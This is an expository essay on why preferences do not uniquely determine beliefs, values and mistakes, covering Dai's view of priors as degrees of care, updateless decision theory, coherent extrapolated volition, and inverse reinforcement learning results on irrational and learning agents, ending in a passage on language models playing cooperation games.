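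Asking a person which option she prefers can still mislead a robot if she can't compare them. Developers commonly train language models by making people choose the better of two responses and using their answers to model what people want. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the robot. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, so the robot treats a gap in her preferences as a series of mistakes and has less reason to defer to her. They conclude that the robot should allow for incomplete preferences.

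Her wavering could mean that she is indifferent between the two options or that she can't compare them. If she is indifferent, she will choose either option every time once it is slightly improved, whereas if she can't compare them, the improvement will often leave her as undecided as before. A system that records only her choices, and never lets her say that she can't choose, would need many such variations to detect the difference.

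Benavoli and colleagues allow the value of an outcome to differ between states. Their robot learns the value of whole acts directly, without splitting it into beliefs and tastes. This avoids the arbitrary assumption that Nau criticises, but an assistant can't tell from these values whether someone is undecided because she is unsure of the facts or unsure what she wants. A good forecast would help a farmer who can't choose between rice and millet because she is unsure about the summer, but it may not help one who is unsure what she wants from the farm.

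## Treating the prior as part of what one values, from 2001

Since 2001 Wei Dai has explored the idea that a person's prior is closer to something she values than to something she believes. On this view, giving a possible world a high prior means caring a lot about what happens there. If that is right, a utility function extracted without her prior leaves out part of what she wants, and an AI that replaces her prior with its own overrides one of her values.

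### A bet across two universes

Dai first made the proposal on a mailing list about theories in which every possible universe exists. Such theories usually give each universe a "measure", a weight that works like a probability. Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, imagined two universes, A with a measure of 0.9 and B with 0.1, whose histories are identical until an experiment has one result in A and another in B. Before the experiment, someone can bet $10 at even odds on A's result, winning $10 in A and losing $10 in B. The standard advice is to take the bet because A has the greater measure. Dai pointed out that this assumes the person cares more about universes with greater measure. Someone who cared only about B would refuse the bet, and Dai saw nothing irrational in that.

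Hal Finney, another member of the list, objected that measure determines what we are likely to experience, so we can't treat it as a label to use or ignore as we like. He compared Dai's bettor to someone in a single universe who faces a 90 per cent chance of A but bets on B because he cares only about what happens if B occurs. Finney granted that this is "rational in a certain sense" but thought it would go badly in practice.

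Dai replied that evolution would soon eliminate such people if there were only one universe. But if both exist, the man who cares about B does very well in B, where Finney does badly, and the reverse holds in A. Finney answered that the two are not equivalent, because each of us is more likely to find himself in the high-measure universe. Dai didn't think this settled what anyone should care about, since people write wills and set up foundations whose effects they will never see.

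Finney also asked what would happen if we simulated two inhabited worlds on a computer. Attaching the number 0.9 to one world and 0.1 to the other wouldn't change the inhabitants' lives, but running one world nine times as often might make its experiences more likely. Dai replied that the inhabitants would notice no difference, and that it still wasn't obvious why they should care nine times as much about the world we ran more often.

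He proposed dropping objective measure. In his view, all possible universes exist, and a person's utility function includes how much she cares about each. If she cares more about universes that a computer could produce quickly, which Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Speed Prior" weights more heavily, she should act as if large-scale quantum computers were impossible.

The strong thesis lacked an account of what Rubin's undivided weights might be, and this supplies one. If the weight of a world and the worth of a prize there are both matters of value, their product is how much a person cares about getting that prize in that world. But Dai's symmetry between the two bettors holds only if there is no fact about which universe a person should expect to find herself in, and Finney thinks there is one.

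### Caring about quantum branches

The philosopher Hilary Greaves reached a similar view from physics. On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. Suppose Alice is about to measure whether a particle's spin is up or down. One of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down". Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that if Alice knows all this, she has nothing to be uncertain about.

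Alice still has to make decisions. In Greaves's example, if she signs a form, her spin-up successor will be force-fed olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Greaves argues that she should weigh her successors' interests by how much she cares about each, and that a rational person cares in proportion to the weights quantum mechanics assigns to the branches. Suppose chocolate is worth 1 to her, olives −1 and nothing 0, and the spin-down branch has a weight of 0.7. Signing is then worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 and not signing is worth 0, so she should sign. This is an ordinary expected utility calculation, with degrees of care in place of probabilities.

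Greaves rejects caring equally about every branch, even though all are equally real, because there is no definite number of branches to share her concern among. A slightly different way of dividing up the world can change the number enormously while leaving the total weight of the branches with chocolate the same. She concedes that nobody can prove that a person must care about branches in proportion to their weight. People who didn't would be consistent, although such people would tend to die out in the high-weight branches. She thinks ordinary self-interest is in the same position, because nobody can prove that a person must care about his own future.

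Greaves's proposal shows that we can treat probabilities as degrees of care without making them a matter of taste. Physics supplies Alice's weights, and Greaves considers anyone who departs from them irrational. Dai's proposal is more radical because it removes any outside standard for the weights.

### Four readings of probability

Dai returned to the subject on LessWrong in 2009. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, he listed four interpretations of probability that he had considered or held at some point, along with their problems.

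| What exists | What a probability measures | Dai's objections |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world is real | Belief about which one it is | It seems arbitrary which world is real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would be very lucky to be alive. We know nothing about the process that picks the real one. |
| All possible worlds are real | Belief about which one I am in | Before observing anything I have no reason to favour any world, yet the weights can't all be equal. |
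| Worlds are real to different degrees | How real each world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about what makes them so. |
| All possible worlds are real | How much I care about each | This is arbitrary too, though values may be allowed to be. It also adds another hard problem to those we already have about values. |

Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem for all of them. A prior that someone holds before observing anything has to represent total ignorance, but any definite prior contains information that others could learn from it.

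The best-known attempt at a neutral starting point is the universal prior, which treats the world as the output of a randomly chosen computer program. Each extra binary digit in a program roughly halves its weight. But a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, so we have to choose a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Dai asks where the information in that choice came from.

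David Matolcsi shows in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) why the choice of machine could matter. On some machine, the program for "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot standing next door at this moment" is very short, because the programming language has Bigfoot built in. Suppose that adding Bigfoot takes 30 bits on an ordinary machine and none on this one. The odds of finding him next door are then about one in a billion on the ordinary machine and even on the other. The programs with and without Bigfoot both predict everything anyone has seen, so past evidence can't help decide between them. Defenders of the universal prior point out that predictions from different machines converge with unlimited evidence, but Matolcsi objects that he wants to know now whether it is safe to go next door.

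This defence is also less useful to someone who thinks of the prior as a degree of care. In a comment on Benya's *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014), Dai recalled that the original motivation for the universal prior wasn't so much that it was the right one. Evidence can make up for a poor choice of prior if the prior is only a starting point for prediction, but not if it expresses what a person cares about, because then there is no correct answer for the evidence to lead her towards.

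Evolution has presumably built useful information into our genes, but Dai argues that we can trust a prior taken from them only so far as evolution resembles Bayesian updating, and evolution would then have needed a prior of its own. *PSA*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, tries to avoid weights by adding up everything that happens in all possible worlds, using a number system in which infinity plus one is greater than infinity. However, the total depends on the order of addition, so we would still have to choose an order.

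Dai came to "lean" towards the caring view because it tolerates arbitrariness best. That tolerance makes the view worth considering but is a weak reason to believe it. His argument shows that nothing settles the prior before the evidence comes in, but not that a person's values settle it. She may have her prior merely because of how her brain developed. Some priors may also be unreasonable even though no formula explains why, which is roughly how Matolcsi feels about giving Bigfoot an even chance of existing.

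### A prior that never changes

Dai's work on updateless decision theory (UDT) gave him another reason to lean this way. Before observing anything, a UDT agent picks the policy that scores best under a fixed prior, and it keeps that prior whatever it later observes.

In everyday cases this leads to the same choices as updating. Before looking outside, the rain-averse walker gave a probability of 0.15 to a clear morning followed by rain and 0.30 to a clear morning followed by a dry day. A plan to leave the umbrella at home on clear mornings contributes 0.15 × 0 + 0.30 × 10 = 3 to her expected utility, and taking it contributes 0.45 × 5 = 2.25. She therefore leaves it, as she did when she updated. (Dividing both by 0.45 gives the 6.7 and 5 we found earlier.) She can ignore cloudy mornings because her plan for clear ones has no effect on them. Seeing the clear sky changes which worlds she can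 affect but not how much weight she gives each one.

The two methods can lead to different choices when what an agent would do after one observation affects what happens to it after another. This could happen if somebody predicts the agent's policy and rewards or punishes it accordingly, as in the counterfactual mugging thought experiment. An agent that updates no longer considers the possibilities it has ruled out, whereas a UDT agent will still make sacrifices to do better in them, weighting them by its original prior.

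This is why UDT's prior behaves like a value. We expect contrary evidence to change a belief, but we don't expect parents to stop caring about a child when they learn that the child is far away. The same property makes a bad prior more dangerous. *In defense of open minded udt* describes "lizard worlds", where lizards reward agents for updating. If a UDT agent gave these worlds enough weight, they could shape its behaviour for ever, even after it saw that it lived somewhere else. An ordinary Bayesian can have a similar problem. He might be convinced from the start that a God who otherwise never intervenes will reward him after death for not eating apples, and nothing he sees in life would change his mind. The essay still considers UDT's problem worse.

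### Beliefs that can still be wrong

If priors are degrees of care, two people who disagree about a coin may seem to just care about different things. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who accepts this view of priors, tried to explain how one of them could still be mistaken.

Garrabrant imagines a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. On his account, he cares nine times as much about the futures in which it lands heads. This means that he would rather have a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails, not that he hopes for heads. Someone who doesn't know the coin is biased gives each result 50 per cent, and Garrabrant wants to say that this person is wrong.

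Garrabrant borrows a distinction from ethics. We want some things for their own sake (terminal values) and others because we think they will help us get those things (instrumental values). We can be wrong about an instrumental value if it doesn't help. Garrabrant calls a belief terminal if it is part of a person's basic allocation of care, and instrumental if she holds it because she thinks it follows from her terminal beliefs. The other person's terminal belief is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of favouring simpler explanations. From this she infers that the coin will behave as coins usually do. She has failed to consider that Garrabrant picked the coin for a thought experiment, so her instrumental belief about the coin is wrong, though her belief in Occam's razor can't be wrong if it is terminal.

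Garrabrant also excludes mathematical uncertainty from this account. Someone who wonders whether the 10,000th digit of pi is a 3 or a 7 has an ordinary probability, which she can improve by calculating. She isn't dividing her concern between two kinds of world, because the digit is the same in all of them.

Matolcsi disagrees about what the terminal beliefs should be. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), he objects that simplicity appeals to us only because we have seen how well simple physical laws work. He therefore gives 0.1 per cent of his care to worlds weighted by simplicity and the rest to worlds weighted in other ways, such as by how dramatic or good they are.

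He thinks he needn't live as if he were in a legend, because evidence limits what he can affect. The most dramatic worlds would probably contain dragons that defy gravity, but the world he sees seems to run on a few simple laws. His actions can help a dramatic world only if some strange story is true, for example that a deity there raises its heirs in dull universes. He gives such stories a weight of 0.1 per cent and cuts it to a quarter because they are contrived. The 99.9 per cent of his care that isn't about simplicity then contributes 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.25, or about 0.025 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent from the simple worlds. So about a fifth of his influence on what he cares about comes through the strange stories. He reduces that share to about 1 per cent because he seems to have unusual influence in the simple worlds and hardly any idea how to help the others.

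Matolcsi admits that he made up his numbers. They still illustrate how a person could learn from experience without changing what she cares about. But he accepts the result partly because it "feels roughly right", which suggests that he is adjusting his weights to fit beliefs he already had.

### Why preferences divide at all

Dai also asked why people seem to have separate beliefs and values. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009) divides the puzzle in two. One part is why human preferences roughly fit expected utility, which requires independence. In one of his examples, we flip a coin and offer someone a choice of four boxes. One contains an apple however the coin lands, and another always contains an orange. The third contains an apple on heads and an orange on tails, and the fourth contains the reverse. Suppose she prefers the last two boxes to the first two because she wants her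 fruit to vary between possible worlds. Her preferences violate independence, so we can't value her fruit in each world separately and add up the results. Such preferences needn't be circular, so Dai doubted the common argument that others could exploit her for money.

The other part is why we describe preferences with a probability function and a utility function when, as Nesov had shown, two probability functions would do and we can mix them freely. Dai wondered whether the division was an accident of evolution rather than a feature of all rational minds. Replies to his post offered several explanations.

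One reason given for separating the prior from the utility function was that it saves computation. If we describe someone's preferences with two probability functions, we have to update both on every piece of evidence, but if we use a prior and a utility function, only the prior changes. This may explain why a mind would have one of each, but not which ones, because every pair on the nurse's line of possible priors has the same advantage.

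Communication could narrow the choice of prior. If two people share a prior and trust each other, one can report her conclusions without passing on all her evidence for the other to reinterpret. Evolution may therefore have favoured minds that shared a prior as far as possible and put their differences into their utility functions. But not every prior can reproduce a given person's preferences, so there may be no single prior that can reproduce the preferences of both people.

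Another reply appealed more directly to evolution. An animal that revised its basic goals whenever it learned something would soon stop pursuing food and sex, so it would leave fewer descendants. On this account, values are what stays fixed while beliefs vary with what the animal senses. A critic raised the case of a dog that stops barking after someone prods it with a hot poker. We can describe the dog as still disliking pain and now believing that barking causes it, but perhaps the brain connections that lead to barking have simply weakened. In that case, nothing in the brain shows whether a belief or a value changed.

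Nesov gave a more deflationary answer, that the prior is just the part of a preference we know how to write down, and utility is our name for the rest. When people analyse a problem, they write down the part they can make precise, such as the odds in a game, apply a formal method to it, and use their own judgement to decide what the results are worth. This view explains why we associate priors with knowledge and science, and why values seem vague. It is convincing as an account of method, but long before anyone wrote down a prior, people distinguished between what they expected and what they hoped for. Dai was also not satisfied, because Nesov's answer doesn't explain why human preferences are independent enough for us to separate out any part at all.

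### Correcting beliefs and keeping values

The division matters for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI work out what an idealised humanity would want and act on that. As Dai describes it, the AI would do this partly by replacing people's "wrong" beliefs with right ones, while treating their values with much more respect.

Dai argues that this depends on a distinction between prior and utility function that preferences don't determine. In the nurse example, an AI with the same forecast would advise the nurse to go or to stay depending on which prior-utility pair it had extracted. One reader replied that how we represent a preference doesn't matter, since the behaviour is the same. Dai answered that it does matter for CEV, and that if it shouldn't, this is an argument against CEV.

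A more modest version of CEV could avoid part of the problem. The AI could keep a person's prior and work out what she would want if she had all the relevant evidence and made no reasoning errors. As with the nurse, it wouldn't need to know which prior-utility pair was hers. In Garrabrant's terms, it would correct her instrumental beliefs and leave her terminal ones alone.

But the AI would still have to distinguish a faulty inference from an unusual prior. Suppose a man bets on a lottery number because it hasn't come up for months. He may have reasoned badly from the assumption that draws are independent, or he may have a prior that favours worlds where numbers come up when they are due. CEV should correct him if he reasoned badly. But if he has the unusual prior, then on the caring view CEV should help him bet, at least until the draws provide enough evidence against such worlds.

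### Wishful thinking, creationism and evidence

In response to Dai's four readings, someone asked why, if priors are up to us, we shouldn't choose one in which everything works out as we would like. Dai replied that we don't choose our priors, just as we don't choose our utility functions. A person could make herself easier to please by assigning infinite utility to everything, but she doesn't, because she cares about how things turn out. She also cares about worlds where things go badly and wants to improve them. Dai asked whether the reader would spend all his money on lottery tickets if someone proved to him that all possible worlds were real. If not, perhaps the reader already cared more about simple worlds.

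Dai also argued that real wishful thinking has a different cause. Our brains reward us for expecting good things, even when bad reasoning leads us to expect them, so we misjudge what our own priors imply. That is an instrumental error, which anyone can criticise on either view. Once a gambler with a wishful prior sees that his ticket has lost, he still has to plan for worlds in which it lost, because those are the only worlds he can still affect.

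Another objection was that a creationist and an atheist would differ only in taste. Dai accepted that choosing the initial weights would become a job for moral philosophy, but denied that this makes all beliefs arbitrary, since they still have to follow from those weights and the evidence. A creationist who shares a geologist's prior and misreads the fossils is still wrong. The difficult case is a creationist who cares almost exclusively about worlds that God created a few thousand years ago, complete with fossils. No fossil could change his mind, but the same is true of an ordinary Bayesian who is almost certain that the world began this way. The difference is that on the ordinary view the Bayesian is mistaken if the Earth is old, while on the caring view there is no fact for the creationist to be mistaken about. Dai's reply doesn't remove this drawback. Matolcsi seems willing to accept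 it, since he thinks people could reasonably give religion more weight than he does because their values differ.

Most of what we call beliefs, such as the nurse's opinion of her new hospital or a farmer's forecast for the summer, combines a prior with evidence. The objection that beliefs depend on evidence and values don't is true of these combinations, but it is weaker than it seems because evidence can't have produced the prior itself. Even someone who accepts the caring view therefore has no reason to want an AI to preserve a farmer's bad forecast if the AI could correct it by adding evidence.

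Finney's objection, unlike these, applies to the prior itself. The reader who asked about wishful thinking remembered trying it when he was younger and then experiencing failure. He took this as evidence that he would go on living in an orderly world. That inference depends on a prior that already favours orderly worlds, so it can't prove that he should have one. But he was saying what he expected to happen to him, not what he cared about, and he seemed to think he could be wrong about it. If he could, a prior involves more than what a person cares about.

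## Inferring beliefs, mistakes and values from behaviour, 2015 to 2026

The nurse, the two farmers and Dai's bettor all acted consistently on their beliefs and values, however unusual these were. Real people also forget things, give in to temptation and walk to shops that have closed. To infer what such a person values, an observer has to decide which of her actions were mistakes, and her choices don't settle that either. The possible error is worse than in the earlier cases, because the observer may conclude that she wants the exact opposite of what she actually wants.

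### An agent who can be wrong

Most methods for inferring values treat mistakes as random noise, but many mistakes are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes she could quit. A method that allowed only for noise might predict her next cigarette perfectly and still infer that she wants to smoke.

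They built a model of an agent who can have false beliefs and can be impatient, and then ran the model in reverse to work out what the agent wants. Each hypothesis about the agent has five parts:

- a utility function over the places she could go
- a prior over states of the world, such as which restaurants are open, which she updates by conditioning on what she sees
- a discount rate *k*, which measures her impatience
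- a type, which says whether she discounts the future at all and, if so, whether she foresees her own impatience
- a precision α, which measures how reliably she picks the action that looks best to her

Together these give each action *a* she might take a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power α × EU(*a*), where EU(*a*) is the expected utility of *a* according to her own beliefs. If α is zero, she acts at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the action with the highest expected utility. The program gives every hypothesis within certain limits the same initial weight, then multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed actions under that hypothesis.

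Impatience here means hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.20 today and $110 in 31 days about $3.40, so she would rather wait for the larger sum. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

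Suppose Alice is looking for lunch. A meal at the vegetarian cafe is worth 24 to her, a donut is worth 10, and *k* is 1. The cafe is seven steps away. One donut shop is four steps away, and another, from the same chain, is five steps away on the shortest route to the cafe. When she sets out, the cafe is worth 24/8 = 3 to her, and the donut shops are worth 2 and about 1.7, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the second donut shop, a donut is worth the full 10, but the cafe is two steps away and worth only 24/3 = 8, so she goes in and has a donut.

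Beth has the same tastes and impatience, but unlike Alice, she knows that she would end up with a donut if she took the short route. She takes a detour of nine steps, which makes the cafe worth 24/10 = 2.4 at the start. This is more than either donut shop is worth, so she gets her vegetarian lunch.

An observer can learn a surprising amount from Alice's failure. If she had simply wanted a donut, she would have gone to the nearer shop. With these distances and no noise, the cafe must be worth more than 16 to her, or she wouldn't have set out for it, and less than 30, or she wouldn't have stopped. (The full model also divides each restaurant's utility into a part received on arrival and a part received a step later, so that it can represent food that is especially tempting up close.)

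Beth's detour is harder to interpret if it passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. If she was confident that it was open, her route fits best with a high utility for noodles. If she wasn't, the model explains her route equally well whatever her utility for noodles is, so that utility can't be inferred from the route.

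As with the umbrella, a stronger belief can therefore make up for a lower value. A 90 per cent chance of noodles worth 20 and a 60 per cent chance of noodles worth 30 both have an expected value of 18. The observer could tell these cases apart by watching Beth on a day when she can see that the shop is open, but only because the model, like Savage's theory, assumes that noodles are worth the same to her whether or not she can see that.

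### How people explain the same behaviour

Alice and Beth are only paths on a map, so nobody could check the model's conclusions against their real preferences. Evans and colleagues instead compared its conclusions with those of human subjects.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier trips that suggested the agent preferred the cafe, and learned that the agent knew the map. They then rated four explanations for either Alice's path or Beth's. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice's path and avoiding temptation for Beth's.

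In the second experiment, people wrote their own explanations without being told anything about the agent's tastes or knowledge. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's. Some suggested that the agent didn't know about the nearer donut shop, or liked the other one better. The three most plausible explanations for each path were the same for people and the model, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. Temptation ranks lower in the model because it explains Alice's path only if her utilities lie in a fairly narrow range.

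In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent eat donuts twice and visit the cafe once. Fifty-four per cent thought the agent preferred the cafe, and the model assigned that preference a probability of 59 per cent. A model that does not allow for impatience infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise.

The agreement between 54 and 59 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reported margin of error, 7 points either way, includes an even split, and because one figure is a share of people while the other is a degree of confidence. The second experiment is more convincing, because people suggested false beliefs and temptation as explanations without being prompted. But the experiments only show that the model interprets strangers' behaviour roughly as people do, so if people share a mistaken theory of each other, the model has the same mistake. Evans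 and colleagues name a better standard than human judgement as a priority for future work.

Their program can also find only the mistakes they described to it. If Alice went into the donut shop because an advertisement had confused her, the program would have to attribute her choice to impatience, false belief, noise or a taste for donuts.

### Planner-reward pairs

In their 2018 conference paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong asked what an observer could learn without such a list of mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all her reasoning, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A planner-reward pair fits her if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces exactly her behaviour.

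The observer in their set-up has every advantage. He knows how the world works, and he knows her complete policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. Even so, very different pairs fit equally well. Here are five for Alice:

| How Alice plans | What Alice values | What a machine would do to maximise that |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Keep her doing exactly what she does now |
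| She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Stop her from doing anything she does now |
| She follows a fixed list of actions and ignores rewards | Nothing | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| She discounts steeply and doesn't foresee it | 24 for the cafe, 10 for a donut | Take her to the cafe |
| She reverses the sign of every reward, then plans as in the row above | −24 for the cafe, −10 for a donut | Keep her away from both, and above all from the cafe |

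The first row describes a perfectly rational woman and the second a perfectly anti-rational one. The planner in the third row ignores the reward function, so we could replace "nothing" with any reward function, and every reward function therefore fits every policy. The last row uses a method that works for any pair. If a planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit her behaviour, so do −*p* and −*R*. The planner −*p* reverses every reward before applying *p*, so the two reversals cancel out.

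Watching the person for longer can't help, because the observer already knows everything she would do. This makes the problem worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. An observer could remove most of that ambiguity by watching a rational person in enough different environments.

A machine that can't tell whether Alice's true reward function is a particular function or its negative can't guarantee to keep its loss below half of the greatest possible loss. Suppose that it could score anything from 0 to 10 under the first function, and that it acts in a way that scores 7, which is 3 short of the best possible score. If Alice's true reward function is the negative, the best possible score is 0 and the machine gets −7, so it falls 7 short. The two shortfalls add up to 10 whatever the machine does, so one of them must be at least 5, which is half of the greatest possible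 shortfall.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

When many theories fit the same data, scientists choose the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong expected readers to suggest this, so they spend most of their paper explaining why it fails. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

We can turn any program that describes a fitting pair into a description of Alice's behaviour by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than her behaviour. The first three pairs in the table are hardly more complicated than her behaviour. Given a program that lists what she does, we need only a line or two to add "give 1 for this and 0 for anything else" and "take the action with the highest reward". These three are therefore among the simplest fitting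 pairs. Even if the shortest description of Alice's behaviour used her real desires, the descriptions of these three pairs would be only slightly longer.

Simplicity can't determine the sign of the reward function either. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra symbols, so the original pair and the reversed pair are always about equally complex.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest ones, though the argument about signs doesn't depend on this. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the pair would need a figure for each. People also disagree about what counts as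 a mistake, so choosing one view adds information that isn't in the behaviour. Proving the conjecture would require a formal definition of a reasonable pair, which would itself largely solve the problem.

As with the universal prior, complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which Alice's true planner and reward function take a single character, but they would already have to know what these are.

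### What normative assumptions would have to supply

People constantly judge each other's aims and errors, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI would also need some of these assumptions to judge people's aims and errors.

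Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the second row of the table, but not the first, in which Alice never makes a mistake. To rule out the first row as well, we have to assume that some of her actions are mistakes and explain how to recognise them. Evans and colleagues did this by assuming that people pursue what they value except when impatience, false beliefs or noise interfere.

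If Alice comes out of the donut shop saying that it was stupid of her to go there, we have some reason to think she wanted the cafe, but only if we assume that she means it and is in a position to know. Her complete policy includes everything she would say, so every pair in the table already accounts for her remark as well as her lunch. Similarly, asking the nurse how likely she is to love the job tells us her prior only if we assume that her answers express her beliefs.

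People are not always reliable judges of what is rational or of their own values. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1974 study in which subjects disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. In other research, people's views of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Someone therefore has to decide which of a person's judgements about herself to trust.

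Inverse reinforcement learning can still work well on clearly defined tasks, such as estimating how drivers choose routes. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few modest assumptions about planners and rewards will be enough to infer the rest from data. Their result shows that Alice's behaviour supports every reward function equally until we assume something about how she plans. This is a version of the weak thesis, not the strong one, since it does not show that Alice has no values.

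### Two different gaps

Separating a person's planner from their reward is a different problem from separating their prior from their utility function. We would still have to choose a prior for the nurse even if we knew she was perfectly rational, and knowing exactly what Alice believes would not settle which planner-reward pair is hers.

Suppose Beth walks to the noodle shop every Tuesday and it is always closed. If we knew that she planned well, we still couldn't tell whether she was fairly sure each week that it would be open, or doubted it but loved noodles enough to try. If we knew instead that she expected it to be closed, she might, for all we know, enjoy the walk or be following a habit that does nothing for her. A real observer knows neither her beliefs nor how well she plans, so he has to make assumptions about both.

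The first gap is also much less dangerous. For every prior on the nurse's line, loving the job is better for her than staying, and staying is better than being unhappy. The pairs differ on how much better, but none implies that she wants to be miserable, whereas a planner-reward pair can. A machine can avoid the first gap by updating her prior, or by acting on her preferences without dividing them into a prior and a utility function. This doesn't close the second gap, because it assumes that we know her preferences. We could define her preferences as whatever she chooses, but then we would have to conclude that Alice wanted the donut and the smoker wants to smoke.

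### Reading the goal from a program

A person's brain contains more information than her behaviour does. In an online exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, another researcher proposed that an AI treat a person as a program and infer its utility function. The AI would use some formal measure of how reasonable it is to call the program an intelligent agent with a given utility function, and choose the function that scores highest. The AI could examine the program's code, its behaviour or both.

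The proposal treats mistakes as the result of limited thinking time and an odd prior. For example, a patient who is 90 per cent sure that homeopathy works better than conventional medicine sees a controlled trial that favours conventional medicine. If she has to choose at once, she takes the homeopathic pill without working out what the trial implies. If she has time to think, she realises that the trial is evidence about which pill works, and she takes the conventional one. A utility function that values taking the pill that works can explain both choices, so the AI would conclude that she wants the pill that works.

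This assumes that the AI can infer the patient's prior along with her values, including her prior about questions she could settle by thinking, and that thinking improves her beliefs. The researcher admitted that a search for both at once might fit the data too freely, but expected the right formula to strike a balance, as scientists manage to when they discover physical laws. Mindermann and Armstrong's result is a reason to doubt this if the AI sees only behaviour. If it sees the code, it can at least distinguish a program that compares consequences from one that follows a list. But it would still need a rule for what counts as having a goal, and the rule would have to exclude the goal of doing whatever the program does, since every program achieves that goal perfectly.

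Christiano objected using the example of a committee whose members want different things. The right account of what the committee wants seems to be some fair bargain among them, and he didn't see why searching for the goal the committee serves most effectively would find that bargain. Suppose one member wants a park, another a library and the third a car park, and they deadlock every year and renew the old budget. The goal they serve most effectively may be to keep the budget as it is, which none of them wants.

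The proposal's defender answered that if the members cooperate efficiently, their decisions will maximise a weighted sum of their utility functions, and the search will find roughly that sum. Christiano replied that almost no real committee is efficient, so this assumes away the difficulty. To find the bargain the members would eventually reach, the AI would have to work out how they would deliberate, and then it might as well use the result directly.

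Christiano suggested that a person may consist of processes with different preferences, or have preferences that change over time or depend on the available options. If so, correcting for the person's mistakes isn't enough, because their behaviour may still not reflect a single goal.

Another participant in the exchange pointed out that nobody would notice if such a procedure went wrong. We can check a prediction of what Alice will do by watching what she does, but no similar test exists for a claim about what she values.

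### Learning from someone who is still learning

Later researchers have made progress by assuming more about the person. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who don't yet know what they like, such as someone who tries different kinds of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. She finds out how much she enjoyed each film, but a recommendation system records only what she watched. The paper contains theorems but no experiments.

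They first assume only that she has "no regret", which means that her average loss, compared with always having chosen the best option, shrinks towards zero. The system can then learn only what she likes best. Suppose she watches thrillers every time. She may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like all films equally. Both possibilities fit her choices, however long the system watches. It can safely recommend another thriller, since the loss from copying her previous choice is hardly more than the loss from her own mistakes. But if no thrillers are left, it can't work out which other film she would prefer.

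They then assume that she chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times her current estimate of how good it is, much as Alice does in Evans and colleagues' model. This assumption makes her less favoured choices informative. If she picks thrillers 70 per cent of the time, comedies 20 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent, and β is 1, the gap between thrillers and comedies is the natural logarithm of 70/20, or about 1.25. The gap between comedies and documentaries is the logarithm of 20/10, or about 0.69. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average error of such estimates shrinks over time if her own estimates improve fast enough. The method recovers only the gaps, so they fix the zero point by convention.

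The system needs a value for β. If β is 2 instead of 1, both gaps are half as large. The system also has to treat every comedy as a kind of mistake, although she may enjoy variety.

The theorem allows her to be wrong at first about what she will enjoy, but her estimates must eventually converge to the truth. It does not cover a viewer who saw one bad documentary at school and wrongly believes for the rest of her life that she hates them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their second assumption is unrealistic as an account of human limits, because it requires her to end up estimating the value of every option perfectly.

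### Preferences and mistakes in language models

Researchers can tell a language model what to value and then test whether they can recover those values from its choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports this test on Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

Each model played three games against a scripted partner, for one to five rounds, and chose a number from 0 to 10 in every round. In the first, players contribute to a public good, and each contribution costs the giver more than it returns to her but benefits the pair overall. In the second, they risk losing part of their money unless they contribute enough together. In the third, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. Each game had 500 scenarios, and choices also affected an environmental score.

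Abels and colleagues explain the choices with a utility function and a set of decision errors, which they estimate together. The utility function weighs the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The errors include discounting the future, looking only one step ahead, repeating the last action and choosing at random.

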